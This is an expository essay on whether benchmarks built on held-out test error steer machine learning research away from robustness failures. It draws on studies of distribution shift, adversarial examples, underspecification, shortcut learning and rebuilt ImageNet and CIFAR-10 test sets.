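# How evaluation benchmarks shape research attention to robustness failures

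## The claim and the terms it uses

In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset and a metric that researchers share to compare methods. Most benchmarks score a model by its error on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source as the training data that the model did not see in training. A model can do well on such data and still fail on photographs from an unfamiliar place, on an input designed to fool it, or in a rare situation where a mistake has serious consequences. Researchers call these robustness failures. Some argue that relying on held-out error leads people to work on these failures less than they otherwise would. This is the steering claim, and it concerns research attention, meaning the share of papers, people, money and citations that a problem receives. It is much harder to test than the observation that benchmarks miss some failures.

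### Training and testing a classifier

To build a program that names the animal in a photograph, developers collect photographs that people have already labeled, called the training set. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels, so the developers do not need to write rules for telling a coyote from a bobcat. Good answers on the training photographs prove little, since the model may have memorized them. The developers therefore test it on other labeled photographs that they set aside beforehand. On this held-out test set, they measure the share of right answers (accuracy) or of wrong ones (test error).

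Test photographs are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source, by the same process, as the training photographs. The test error then estimates how often the model would err on further photographs of that kind. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for this inference, which apply only to photographs of that kind: the test data must have played no part in building the model, they must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them.

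A test set becomes a benchmark when many groups use it to compete. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a benchmark consists of a problem, a fixed split into training and test data, a metric, and a public leaderboard. The best score on the leaderboard is called the "state of the art". A typical benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that report results on it. On the larger ImageNet challenge, which has a thousand classes, researchers cut the error rate from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that machine learning researchers now justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the state of the art on a relevant benchmark. Researchers therefore use the score both to estimate how often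 a model errs and to decide which methods count as advances. The claim that benchmarks steer research attention is mostly about the second use.

### Failures behind a good score

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) measured one using images from camera traps, the motion- or heat-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. An animal classifier was trained on images from ten of 20 camera locations in the American Southwest. At those ten sites, most images from even-numbered days were used for training, and images from odd-numbered days were used for testing. The classifier got 19.06% of the animal images in that test set wrong, compared with 41.04% at nine sites absent from its training data. The species and region were the same and the overall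 mix of animals was similar, so the new backgrounds and lighting probably caused the increase. A benchmark built only from the ten familiar sites would have missed the higher error rate.

Newer models have narrowed this gap without closing it. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, ran several on a version of the same dataset, with each image cropped to the animal. The most accurate, WildCLIP, erred on 8.3% of images from familiar sites and 15.5% from new ones. For the 2018 classifier on cropped images the figures were 8.14% and 19.56%. The two studies filtered and cropped the images differently, so the comparison is rough, but error at familiar sites has hardly moved while error at new sites has fallen by about a fifth. (The paper's headline result, a drop in accuracy from 84.77% on African images to 16.17% on American ones, mixes the change of place with a change of species.)

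An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a model err, whereas images from a new camera site are unfamiliar by accident. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a "hardly perceptible" change to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different images. In the best-known illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), an ImageNet classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after an invisible change to the image.

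Goodfellow and colleagues' method calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the model's error, then moves every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction. A linear model, which computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, shows why this is so effective. If an attacker shifts each of *n* pixels by ε in the harmful direction, the sum changes by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of the weights. The total change therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes only slightly. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, which is why ordinary blemishes in a photograph do far less damage. On handwritten 3s and 7s, a linear classifier had an error rate of 1.6% on the ordinary digits and 99% on the altered ones. The alteration was visible, but people could still read the digits easily. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both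 Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the definition of an adversarial example does not require the change to be invisible. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers with excellent test scores to a "Potemkin village".

A decade of defensive work has reduced this weakness, with some loss of accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models trained to resist attack. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under a standard attack, which can change each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on unaltered images. An attack still nearly quadruples the most robust model's error rate, and that model would rank well down a leaderboard based on held-out accuracy alone.

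A corner case is a rare input or combination of conditions on which a failure may be severe, and it requires neither an attacker nor a new source of data. On the night of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The facts come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary of its investigation. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. According to the full report, it labeled her "vehicle", then "other", alternated between the two several times, and then labeled her "bicycle", "other" and "bicycle" again. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it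 repeatedly treated her as a stationary object or as traffic staying in the next lane. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her within its braking limits.

The classifier was not solely to blame for the death. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator, who was looking at a phone, and it listed the company's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. But a test set of street scenes might contain very few images that combine night driving, a bicycle and a person crossing away from a crosswalk, even though each is common. An error on one of those images would lower a model's score no more than mistaking a van for a truck.

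### The claim as its authors made it

In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (December 2021), Rostamzadeh, Greer and two colleagues at Google argued that the field's habit of centering testing on data distributions "actively discourages researchers and developers from looking into other sources of robustness failures". Their main example of such a source is the corner case with severe effects.

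A standard metric averages over all test images with equal weight, so if few of them show people, mistakes about people barely change the score. It also counts every kind of mistake equally, so mistaking a person for an animal counts as much as mistaking a cat for a dog. Missing a stop sign counts the same whether or not a pedestrian is nearby. This is why they warn that a system with 99% accuracy may have severe weaknesses in the remaining 1%. If one model confuses makes of car in 100 of 10,000 street images and another overlooks pedestrians in 100 of them, a leaderboard ranks the two models equally.

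They recognize the importance of testing on shifted data, but they extend their criticism to datasets like Beery's. A test at new camera sites still estimates how likely an error is, averaged over a dataset, and a rare, grave mistake is as hard to find within a 41% error rate as within a 19% one. They distinguish estimating an error rate, on any data, from looking for particular failures, as software engineers do when they write a test for a specific stress condition. Their recommendations follow the software engineers' approach. Their criticism is therefore broader than a complaint about in-distribution data. If many researchers turned to benchmarks for distribution shift, that would count against the narrower complaint but not the broader one.

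The paper argues its point without measuring what researchers do. It contains no count of publications and no survey of the people who supposedly feel discouraged. It also mentions a fair number of exceptions, including tests that score subgroups of people separately and tests that make small controlled changes to an input, but objects that these remain scattered efforts outside the standard process. Its closest evidence about how researchers choose topics is a remark that fairness research in language processing concentrates on gender bias because datasets with gender labels are easier to assemble. That explanation is plausible, but it concerns the effort of building datasets rather than the influence of test scores.

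*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the complaint that high benchmark scores may not hold up under mild perturbations or shifts. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), robustness is the only risk category without a benchmark devoted mainly to it.

### The argument in four premises

Between "the test cannot see these failures" and "researchers neglect them" there are several steps, and the steering claim needs all of them:

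1. Held-out error on ID data cannot show robustness failures.
2. Lowering that error does not remove the failures as a by-product.
3. Held-out error on ID data dominates published evaluation.
4. Researchers work on what benchmarks reward.

Conclusion: robustness failures get less attention than they would under other conventions of evaluation.

A low held-out error does not rule out these failures, as the digit classifier whose error went from 1.6% to 99% proves. Two models with the same held-out error that behave differently after a shift or under attack would prove more, because the score alone could not be used to tell them apart.

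A test that is blind to robustness failures would do little harm if robustness improved along with scores, because researchers pursuing held-out accuracy would also be improving robustness unintentionally. Hardt's essay gives some support for this possibility, reporting that models that rank higher on ImageNet tend to rank higher on other datasets too, although their accuracies change from one dataset to another. Testing it requires measuring many models, weak and strong, on both ordinary and difficult data to see whether the failures decrease as test error does. The answer may well differ between new camera sites and deliberate attacks.

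Whether held-out error dominates published work can be checked by counting which evaluations a sample of papers reports, preferably over several years. Such a count describes what researchers report, which may differ from what they pay attention to. A group may spend months on stress tests and never publish the results, or add a robustness figure because a reviewer asked for it and give it no further thought.

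The claim that benchmarks pull researchers toward some problems and away from others is causal, and it is the hardest of the four to support. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues use history to argue for it. They write that in the 1960s chess drew the field toward deep tree search at the expense of other approaches. But a popular benchmark alongside a neglected problem is weak evidence by itself that the benchmark caused the neglect. The problem may be neglected because it is difficult or unfunded, and the benchmark may be popular because researchers already cared about its subject. Better evidence would come from cases where the benchmark changed and other things stayed roughly the same, from reviewers' decisions, or from researchers' own accounts of why they picked a topic.

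The conclusion is counterfactual because it compares the attention robustness receives with the attention it would receive if the field judged models differently, which nobody can observe. It could be true even if there were thousands of papers on adversarial examples, since there might have been more, and a shortage of papers on corner cases would not establish it. The comparison also depends on how else the field might judge models. Researchers might work less on robustness than they do now if they had no shared benchmarks, and more if leaderboards included stress tests.

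## What held-out test error measures and what it leaves out

The steering claim's first premise is that held-out error on in-distribution data cannot show robustness failures. Statistical theory specifies exactly what this error estimates, so we can settle much of the premise with arithmetic. The rest requires experiments on trained models, which show whether the gaps that are possible in theory occur in practice.

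### Expected error and its estimate

Suppose that photographs and their correct labels come from a fixed source, which statisticians describe as a probability distribution *P*. A model *f* takes a photograph *x* and returns a label. A loss function ℓ compares that answer with the correct label *y*, and in simple classification it equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected error, or risk, is the average loss over everything the source could produce:

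*R*<sub>P</sub>(*f*) = E<sub>(x,y)~P</sub> [ ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) ]

Nobody can compute this number, because nobody has every photograph. The test error replaces it with an average over *n* test photographs:

*R̂*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>), *y*<sub>i</sub>)

The test error approaches the expected error as *n* grows, provided the test examples are fresh, independent draws from *P*. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the two differ by *t* or more is at most 2exp(−2*nt*²). With 10,000 test images, the test error falls within 1.4 percentage points of the expected error at least 95% of the time. This bound holds for any model and any source, so developers can rely on it without understanding how the model works.

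In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the guarantee from held-out test error as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. It doesn't cover performance on other distributions or how errors are spread within the training distribution.

### Three other kinds of error

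People who use a model may care more about its expected error on a different distribution *Q*, which has the same formula with *Q* in place of *P*. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) lists the standard ways *P* and *Q* can differ. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not, as when a biologist moves a camera to a new site. Under prior probability shift, the labels become more or less frequent, as when pneumonia is more common at one hospital than at another. Under concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes, perhaps because two hospitals use different criteria to distinguish pneumonia from a harmless shadow. Most real shifts combine these types.

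A low error under *P* limits the error under *Q* only if the two distributions are similar enough. A model with a 5% expected error is wrong on cases that make up 5% of *P*, and *Q* might consist entirely of such cases. If no combination of input and label is more than *k* times as likely under *Q* as under *P*, the error under *Q* is at most *k* times the error under *P*. With a 5% error under *P*, *k* = 20 already allows a 100% error under *Q*. Photographs from a new camera site may have zero probability under *P*, in which case no value of *k* satisfies this condition.

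Worst-case error supposes that an adversary may alter each input before the model receives it. Let Δ be the set of allowed changes, such as all those that keep every pixel within a few steps of its original value. The worst-case error is then

E<sub>(x,y)~P</sub> [ max<sub>δ∈Δ</sub> ℓ(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) ],

which is the share of inputs on which at least one allowed change makes the model err. Leaving the image alone is one of the allowed changes, so the worst-case error is never lower than the ordinary error. The ordinary error is a floor for it and says nothing about the ceiling, as the attack on the linear digit classifier showed.

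Cost-weighted error replaces the loss of 0 or 1 with the harm each answer would do, which can depend on the input, the correct label and the wrong answer. If no mistake can do more harm than *C*, the average harm is at most *C* times the error rate. This bound is too loose to be useful when a typical mistake mislabels a van but the worst one causes a death.

### Two models that change places

A model can have a lower overall test error than another model and still make more errors on rare images. Consider a hypothetical test set of 10,000 street images, 100 of them of a rare kind, such as people pushing bicycles at night. Model A makes 500 errors, 60 of them on rare images, while Model B makes 600 errors, 5 of them on rare images. Model A ranks first, with an overall error of 5% against 6%. This gap is unlikely to be due to luck, since it is about three times what sampling noise would typically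 produce.

A is wrong on 60% of the rare images and 4.4% of the others. B is wrong on 5% and 6.0%. Now suppose that the developers install the system in a district where rare images make up 30% of the inputs:

- Model A: 0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 4.4% ≈ 21%
- Model B: 0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 6.0% ≈ 6%

Both models and their error rates on each kind of image are unchanged. The table adds each model's worst-case error rate over all possible mixes of the two kinds, and its total weighted error on the original test set, with an error on a rare image counting ten times as much as any other.

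| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the test set (1% rare) | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Error with 30% rare images | 21.1% | 5.7% |
| Error under the worst possible mix | 60% | 6.0% |
| Cost on the test set, rare errors counting ten times | 1,040 | 645 |

A ranks first only on the first row. B overtakes it without a large shift, once rare images exceed about 2.8% of inputs. With the original mix, B also does better once an error on a rare image is more than about 2.8 times as serious as another error. Frequency and seriousness have similar effects because both change the weight of the same errors.

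The example also shows that the first premise is too strong as worded. A's 60 errors on rare images are in the test results, and anyone who scores the rare images separately will find them. D'Amour and colleagues call this a stratified evaluation, and it needs no new data. For corner cases, then, the premise is true of the single average on a leaderboard but only partly true of held-out testing in general.

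Splitting the results requires someone to suspect that the rare kind matters and to mark which images belong to it. It also makes the estimates much less precise. For 100 images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of almost 14 points, ten times the margin for the whole set. If a dangerous combination occurs once in 100,000 images, a test set of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. Splitting ID images also can't show how a model handles a camera site or an attack that the data do not include.

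### Equal scores, different models

A and B had different scores. A harder problem for held-out testing would be models that score the same on the test but perform differently on other data. D'Amour and colleagues found this even among models produced by the same training procedure. They call a procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out ID data, just as a system of equations with too many unknowns has many solutions. If developers select by ID score alone, their choice among these models is arbitrary.

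In one experiment, researchers trained the same image classifier, a ResNet-50, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the model's starting values. On ordinary ImageNet images, the 50 models averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, so they would have been nearly tied on a leaderboard. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose more than twentyfold, to 2.4 points. If the spread was roughly bell-shaped, the best and worst models would have been about ten points apart. Accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict which models would do better, because its correlation with accuracy on each kind of corrupted image was too weak to distinguish from zero.

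All 50 models lost accuracy, about 56 points on average. Underspecification explains why they lost different amounts, but not why they all lost so much. The spread between models was much smaller in some tests, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points on brightened images and 0.2 on ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The models had similar accuracy on ObjectNet but often classified individual images differently. Any two gave different answers on 51% of its images, on average, compared with about 25% of ordinary images from the same classes.

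More training data helped unevenly. The team repeated the exercise with 30 copies of BiT, a larger model first trained on a much larger set of images. Average accuracy on pixelated images rose to 55.5%, and the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points. On low-contrast images, however, the copies varied more than the ResNets had, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points compared with 0.8 for the ResNets. The team found a similar pattern in a system for detecting diabetic eye disease, where ten versions differed more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set.

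The problem persists in recent systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a two-billion-parameter speech recognizer on 460 hours of recorded audiobooks, using six random seeds. The six error rates lay within 0.04 points of one another on held-out audiobook recordings. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, they spread over 8.57 points, and the seed with the lowest audiobook error had the highest error. Harder recordings explain only part of the wider spread. The standard deviation was 1.1% of the average error on easy audiobook recordings, 4.7% on difficult ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. A version four times as large, tested with three seeds, showed the same pattern less strongly, with a spread of 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

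One remedy is to train several copies of a model from different random seeds and keep the one that does best under stress. This works only if that copy's advantage carries over to new data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined certified robustness, meaning a proof that no change to the input below a given size will alter the model's answer. For classifiers of handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For models trained on the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation was weak in at least one setting, so a seed chosen for its results on one test set might not do well on another.

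### Shortcuts that raise the score

Underspecification explains how a good test score can leave a model's behavior undetermined, and research on shortcuts explains what the model may be doing instead of the intended task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on in-distribution test data but fails under a shift where the intended rule would still work.

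Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which a network has to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules sort these pictures correctly, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. The in-distribution test pictures follow the same pattern, so all three rules also work on them, and no number of additional in-distribution pictures would distinguish the rules. The researchers trained a standard fully connected network and then moved the objects around. Its performance dropped to chance, which showed that it had relied on position. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut because of how it is built. The training data fit all three rules, so the network's design determined which one it learned.

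In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a model on images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. The model's AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana University's network, which had supplied no training data.

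Much of the high score could come from recognizing the hospital. A rule that scored each X-ray only by the pneumonia rate at its hospital reached an AUC of 0.861 on the joint test set. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital without it. The pneumonia model's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH, which suggests that the joint figure depended heavily on telling the two hospitals apart.

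Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing how the cases were split between the hospitals. With equal rates at both hospitals, the resulting model scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the held-out score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score was 0.641. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the apparent decline there is uncertain, but the large gain on the held-out test clearly did not carry over.

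The shortcut in the pneumonia experiment is a worse problem for held-out testing than the one in the stars and moons example, where the shortcut and the intended rule earn the same score and the test can't distinguish them. In the pneumonia experiment the shortcut earns a higher score, so a developer who picks the model with the best held-out result will tend to pick one that uses it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because the best possible ID model has to exploit the misleading clue, and they treat underspecification as a separate problem. An additional stress test can address underspecification by breaking a tie between models with equal ID scores, but avoiding a structural shortcut may mean accepting a lower ID score.

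In the pneumonia study, however, models trained at a single hospital did about as well on images from Indiana as on their own held-out images, and performance clearly dropped in only three of five comparisons. Testing on shifted data exposes a shortcut only if the shift breaks the correlation that the shortcut depends on.

### What the test was for

Defenders of held-out testing can accept all of this and still deny that the method is at fault, because it is meant to catch overfitting and compare learning methods, and it does both. A model overfits when it fits the peculiarities of its training examples at the expense of new ones. In the extreme case, it memorizes the training examples. Rostamzadeh and colleagues criticize the convention but grant in the same paper that held-out tests guard against overfitting. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) adds that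 there would be little need for a test set if theory could guarantee how a model will perform on new data. Theory usually cannot guarantee this, so researchers measure performance on held-out data.

The history supports the defenders of held-out test error. In the mid-1980s many funders were wary of artificial intelligence because it had often promised more than it delivered. *Datasets*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes how Charles Wayne, a program manager at the US defense research agency DARPA, responded by grading speech recognition projects on shared datasets. One of these datasets, TIMIT, already had separate training and test portions. The grading was meant to show whether the research was making progress, not whether a particular recognizer was safe to install.

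MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten digits, was designed from the start for comparing methods. An early leaderboard from 1999 ranged from 12.0% error for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for the best neural network. The digits came from an older government collection in which Census Bureau employees had written the training set and high school students the test set. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups before dividing the data again, which removed the distribution shift between the original training and test sets. This allowed a cleaner comparison of methods but made the score less informative about unfamiliar handwriting.

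*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. A learner-centered evaluation tests a model to judge the learning method that produced it. An application-centered evaluation aims to predict what will happen when people use the model in a particular setting. The paper compares asking "is this a good model?" to asking "is this a good glass?", where the answer depends on whether the glass is for a toddler or for a dinner with the boss. In a learner-centered evaluation, "robustness" tends to mean that the method works despite flawed or altered training data, while in an application-centered one it tends to mean that the finished model works despite altered inputs.

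By their account, treating a test score as evidence that a model is fit for use requires six assumptions. These are that only consequences matter, that the model can be judged apart from its surroundings, that the inputs can be ignored once the model's answers are known, that benefits and harms fit on a single numerical scale, that all errors are equally bad, and that the test data resemble the data in use. Someone who installs model A in a car because of its 5% error makes at least three of these assumptions by ignoring which images it gets wrong, how much harm those mistakes do, and how common such images will be. A benchmark for distribution shift typically drops only the assumption about test data, which is why Rostamzadeh and colleagues were not satisfied with such benchmarks either.

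The defense is right about the purpose of held-out testing, but it does not rebut the first premise. People who make this defense accept that the score leaves out robustness failures, and they blame those who read too much into it. It is hard to blame only those readers, because benchmarks have traditionally had both uses, as Groh notes. Someone who describes a lower ImageNet error as progress in recognizing objects is already treating the benchmark as a model of the real world.

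Held-out test error also has weaknesses when used for the purpose its defenders intend. A benchmark usually scores one trained model, but a claim about a learning method is about how its models perform across many possible training sets and random seeds. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) defines the two quantities separately and warns that unstable rankings can spread misleading conclusions through the literature. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) simulated comparisons in medical imaging and found that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another. More runs and larger test sets can address this problem.

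Repeating the training cannot correct for the choice of distribution. A method that exploits the identity of the hospital will beat one that ignores it on every held-out X-ray test that pools Mount Sinai with the NIH. If "better method" means better at reading X-rays from any hospital, this learner-centered ranking is wrong. The pneumonia models are thus an exception to the stable rankings in Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Finding out how common such exceptions are takes measurements on many models and many kinds of shift.

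## Whether higher test accuracy brings robustness with it

The steering claim's second premise is that lowering held-out error does not also remove robustness failures. Since 2019, several groups have tested this premise by evaluating many models on both ordinary and shifted data. Their results conflict, partly because they studied different shifts and chose their models differently.

### Rebuilt test sets

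In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original creators' steps as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 pictures from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two graduate students on the team took the role of the original student labelers. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and paid crowd workers to check them under the original instructions. They then tested models published over a decade on the old and new images.

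All the models did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. The team estimated that the ImageNet loss equaled about five years of progress.

Chance cannot explain drops of this size, since the margin of error was about one point. The drops also don't fit a more worrying explanation, that researchers had tuned their models to the old test images by reusing them for years. The newest models had undergone the most tuning, so they should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. The rankings barely changed. The top ImageNet model came third on the new images, the fourth came first, and AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, was 64th on both. The team recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the new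 candidate images. The new test sets were evidently a little harder, which makes them an accidental and very mild distribution shift.

These results are good evidence that improving accuracy on the old tests also improved accuracy on the new ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and on ImageNet with about 1.1. Whether the newer models were also more robust depends on whether one measures the drop in accuracy or the relative increase in error rate. The best CIFAR-10 model lost only 2.9 points, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. An older method lost 12.5 points, but its error rate less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%.

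Model rankings can stay the same under a much larger change of data if the models are trained on the new data. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the same size as ImageNet, with a thousand classes of a thousand images each, but different in most other ways. They chose unrelated classes that ImageNet lacks and selected web images by their captions alone, without anyone checking the labels. They then trained six well-known designs from scratch on it, from AlexNet to the much newer ConvNeXt. The best reached about 50% accuracy, compared with about 85% on ImageNet, but the six ranked in the same order on both datasets, and each improved on its predecessors by a similar proportion.

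ImageNot supports held-out testing as a way to compare learning methods. It provides little evidence about robustness, because each network was tested on the same kind of data it was trained on. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) kept ImageNet's classes but collected new images based on their captions, and models trained on the original ImageNet did significantly worse on them. A developer can therefore rely on the ImageNot result when choosing which design to train, but a model that has already been trained may do worse on images collected in a different way.

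### A straight line between two accuracies

Comparing losses fairly requires a scale on which a gain from 50% to 60% can be compared with a gain from 98% to 99%. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) uses the probit transform, which replaces an accuracy with the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a bell curve has that share of its area to the left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. Equal steps on this scale correspond to smaller gains in accuracy as a model approaches 100%.

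The transform makes the CIFAR-10 results look much simpler. Seven of the models that Recht and colleagues tested had original accuracies between 85.6% and 98.4%. On the new images they lost between 2.9 and 12.5 points, but on the probit scale each lost between 0.42 and 0.48. By this measure, the best model started with higher accuracy but was no more robust than the worst.

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's transformed accuracy on ID data against its transformed accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts the points fell close to a straight line:

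Φ<sup>−1</sup>(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ *a* · Φ<sup>−1</sup>(accuracy on ID data) + *b*

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the probit transform, and *a* and *b* depend on the shift but not on the model. The table gives R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.996 |
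| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, models pretrained on ImageNet | Unfamiliar cameras | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | Unfamiliar cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with random noise | 0.44 |

Where the fit was closest, changing the network's size, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but not off it. Old methods such as nearest neighbors, which labels an image by finding similar ones in the training set, lay on the same line as modern networks.

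A simplified case shows how such a line can arise. Suppose that there are two classes and that the images of each scatter evenly, with standard deviation σ, around a center of their own in a space of *d* dimensions. The shift rescales the distance between the centers by a factor α and the scatter by a factor γ. It also moves the two centers a distance β in opposite directions along a random line Δ. For a linear classifier whose weights form a vector θ of length 1,

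new probit score = (α/γ) · (old probit score) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ)

The first term gives the same line for every classifier, and the second gives each classifier's departure from it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given θ, so θ·Δ is typically about 1/√*d* in magnitude. For a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 numbers, that is less than 0.02. An attacker who knows the classifier can instead point Δ directly against θ, making θ·Δ equal to −1, which is more than fifty times as large in magnitude. If real images behaved like this, models would stay on the line under accidental shifts but depart from it under deliberate attacks.

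Real images are more complicated, but one prediction of the theory held up, which is that the line should become less precise if the shift changes the shape of the scatter, as uniform random noise does. When the team instead added noise with the same correlations as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

If most models lie on a line, a higher score on shifted data may only mean that a model is better at the original task. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as the accuracy a model has on shifted data beyond what the line predicts:

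ρ(*f*) = acc<sub>shifted</sub>(*f*) − *L*(acc<sub>ID</sub>(*f*))

*L*(*x*) is the accuracy on shifted data expected of an ordinary model with ID accuracy *x*. A model on the line has zero effective robustness, however accurate it is. Because a technique could raise ρ just by lowering a model's ID accuracy, the team added a second measure, relative robustness, which is how much the technique changes a given model's accuracy on shifted data. A useful technique has to improve both measures.

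The team ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The models included 78 ordinary ones used to fit the baseline, 86 that used techniques meant to increase robustness, and 30 trained on much more data. Most of the conditions were synthetic, such as blur, simulated fog or an attack, but seven used unmodified images, including the rebuilt ImageNet test set and photographs of objects in unusual settings. Many of the techniques worked well on the synthetic shifts, but hardly any helped on the natural ones. Among the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test set had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on corrupted images, and −0.05 with robustness to attack.

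Extra training data was the main exception, but it did not help reliably. In the best case, it narrowed the loss on the rebuilt ImageNet test from 8.6 points to 7.5. One network trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness, meaning it scored slightly below what its accuracy on the original test predicted. The gains were much larger on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. There, extra data raised accuracy by up to 29 points above the prediction, and some special training methods also helped.

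This evidence both weakens and supports the steering claim. On most of these natural shifts, work on ImageNet accuracy had improved accuracy on the shifted data about as much as work on robustness had. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, similarly reported that none of the methods they tested for coping with unfamiliar sources of data beat carefully run ordinary training. Neglecting robustness research would have done little harm if this was the best it could do. But the field had also made little progress on the part of the problem that accuracy does not solve. A better classifier was clearly possible, because Taori and colleagues chose carefully checked test sets with readable images, and experiments had found people about equally accurate on the old and rebuilt ImageNet tests.

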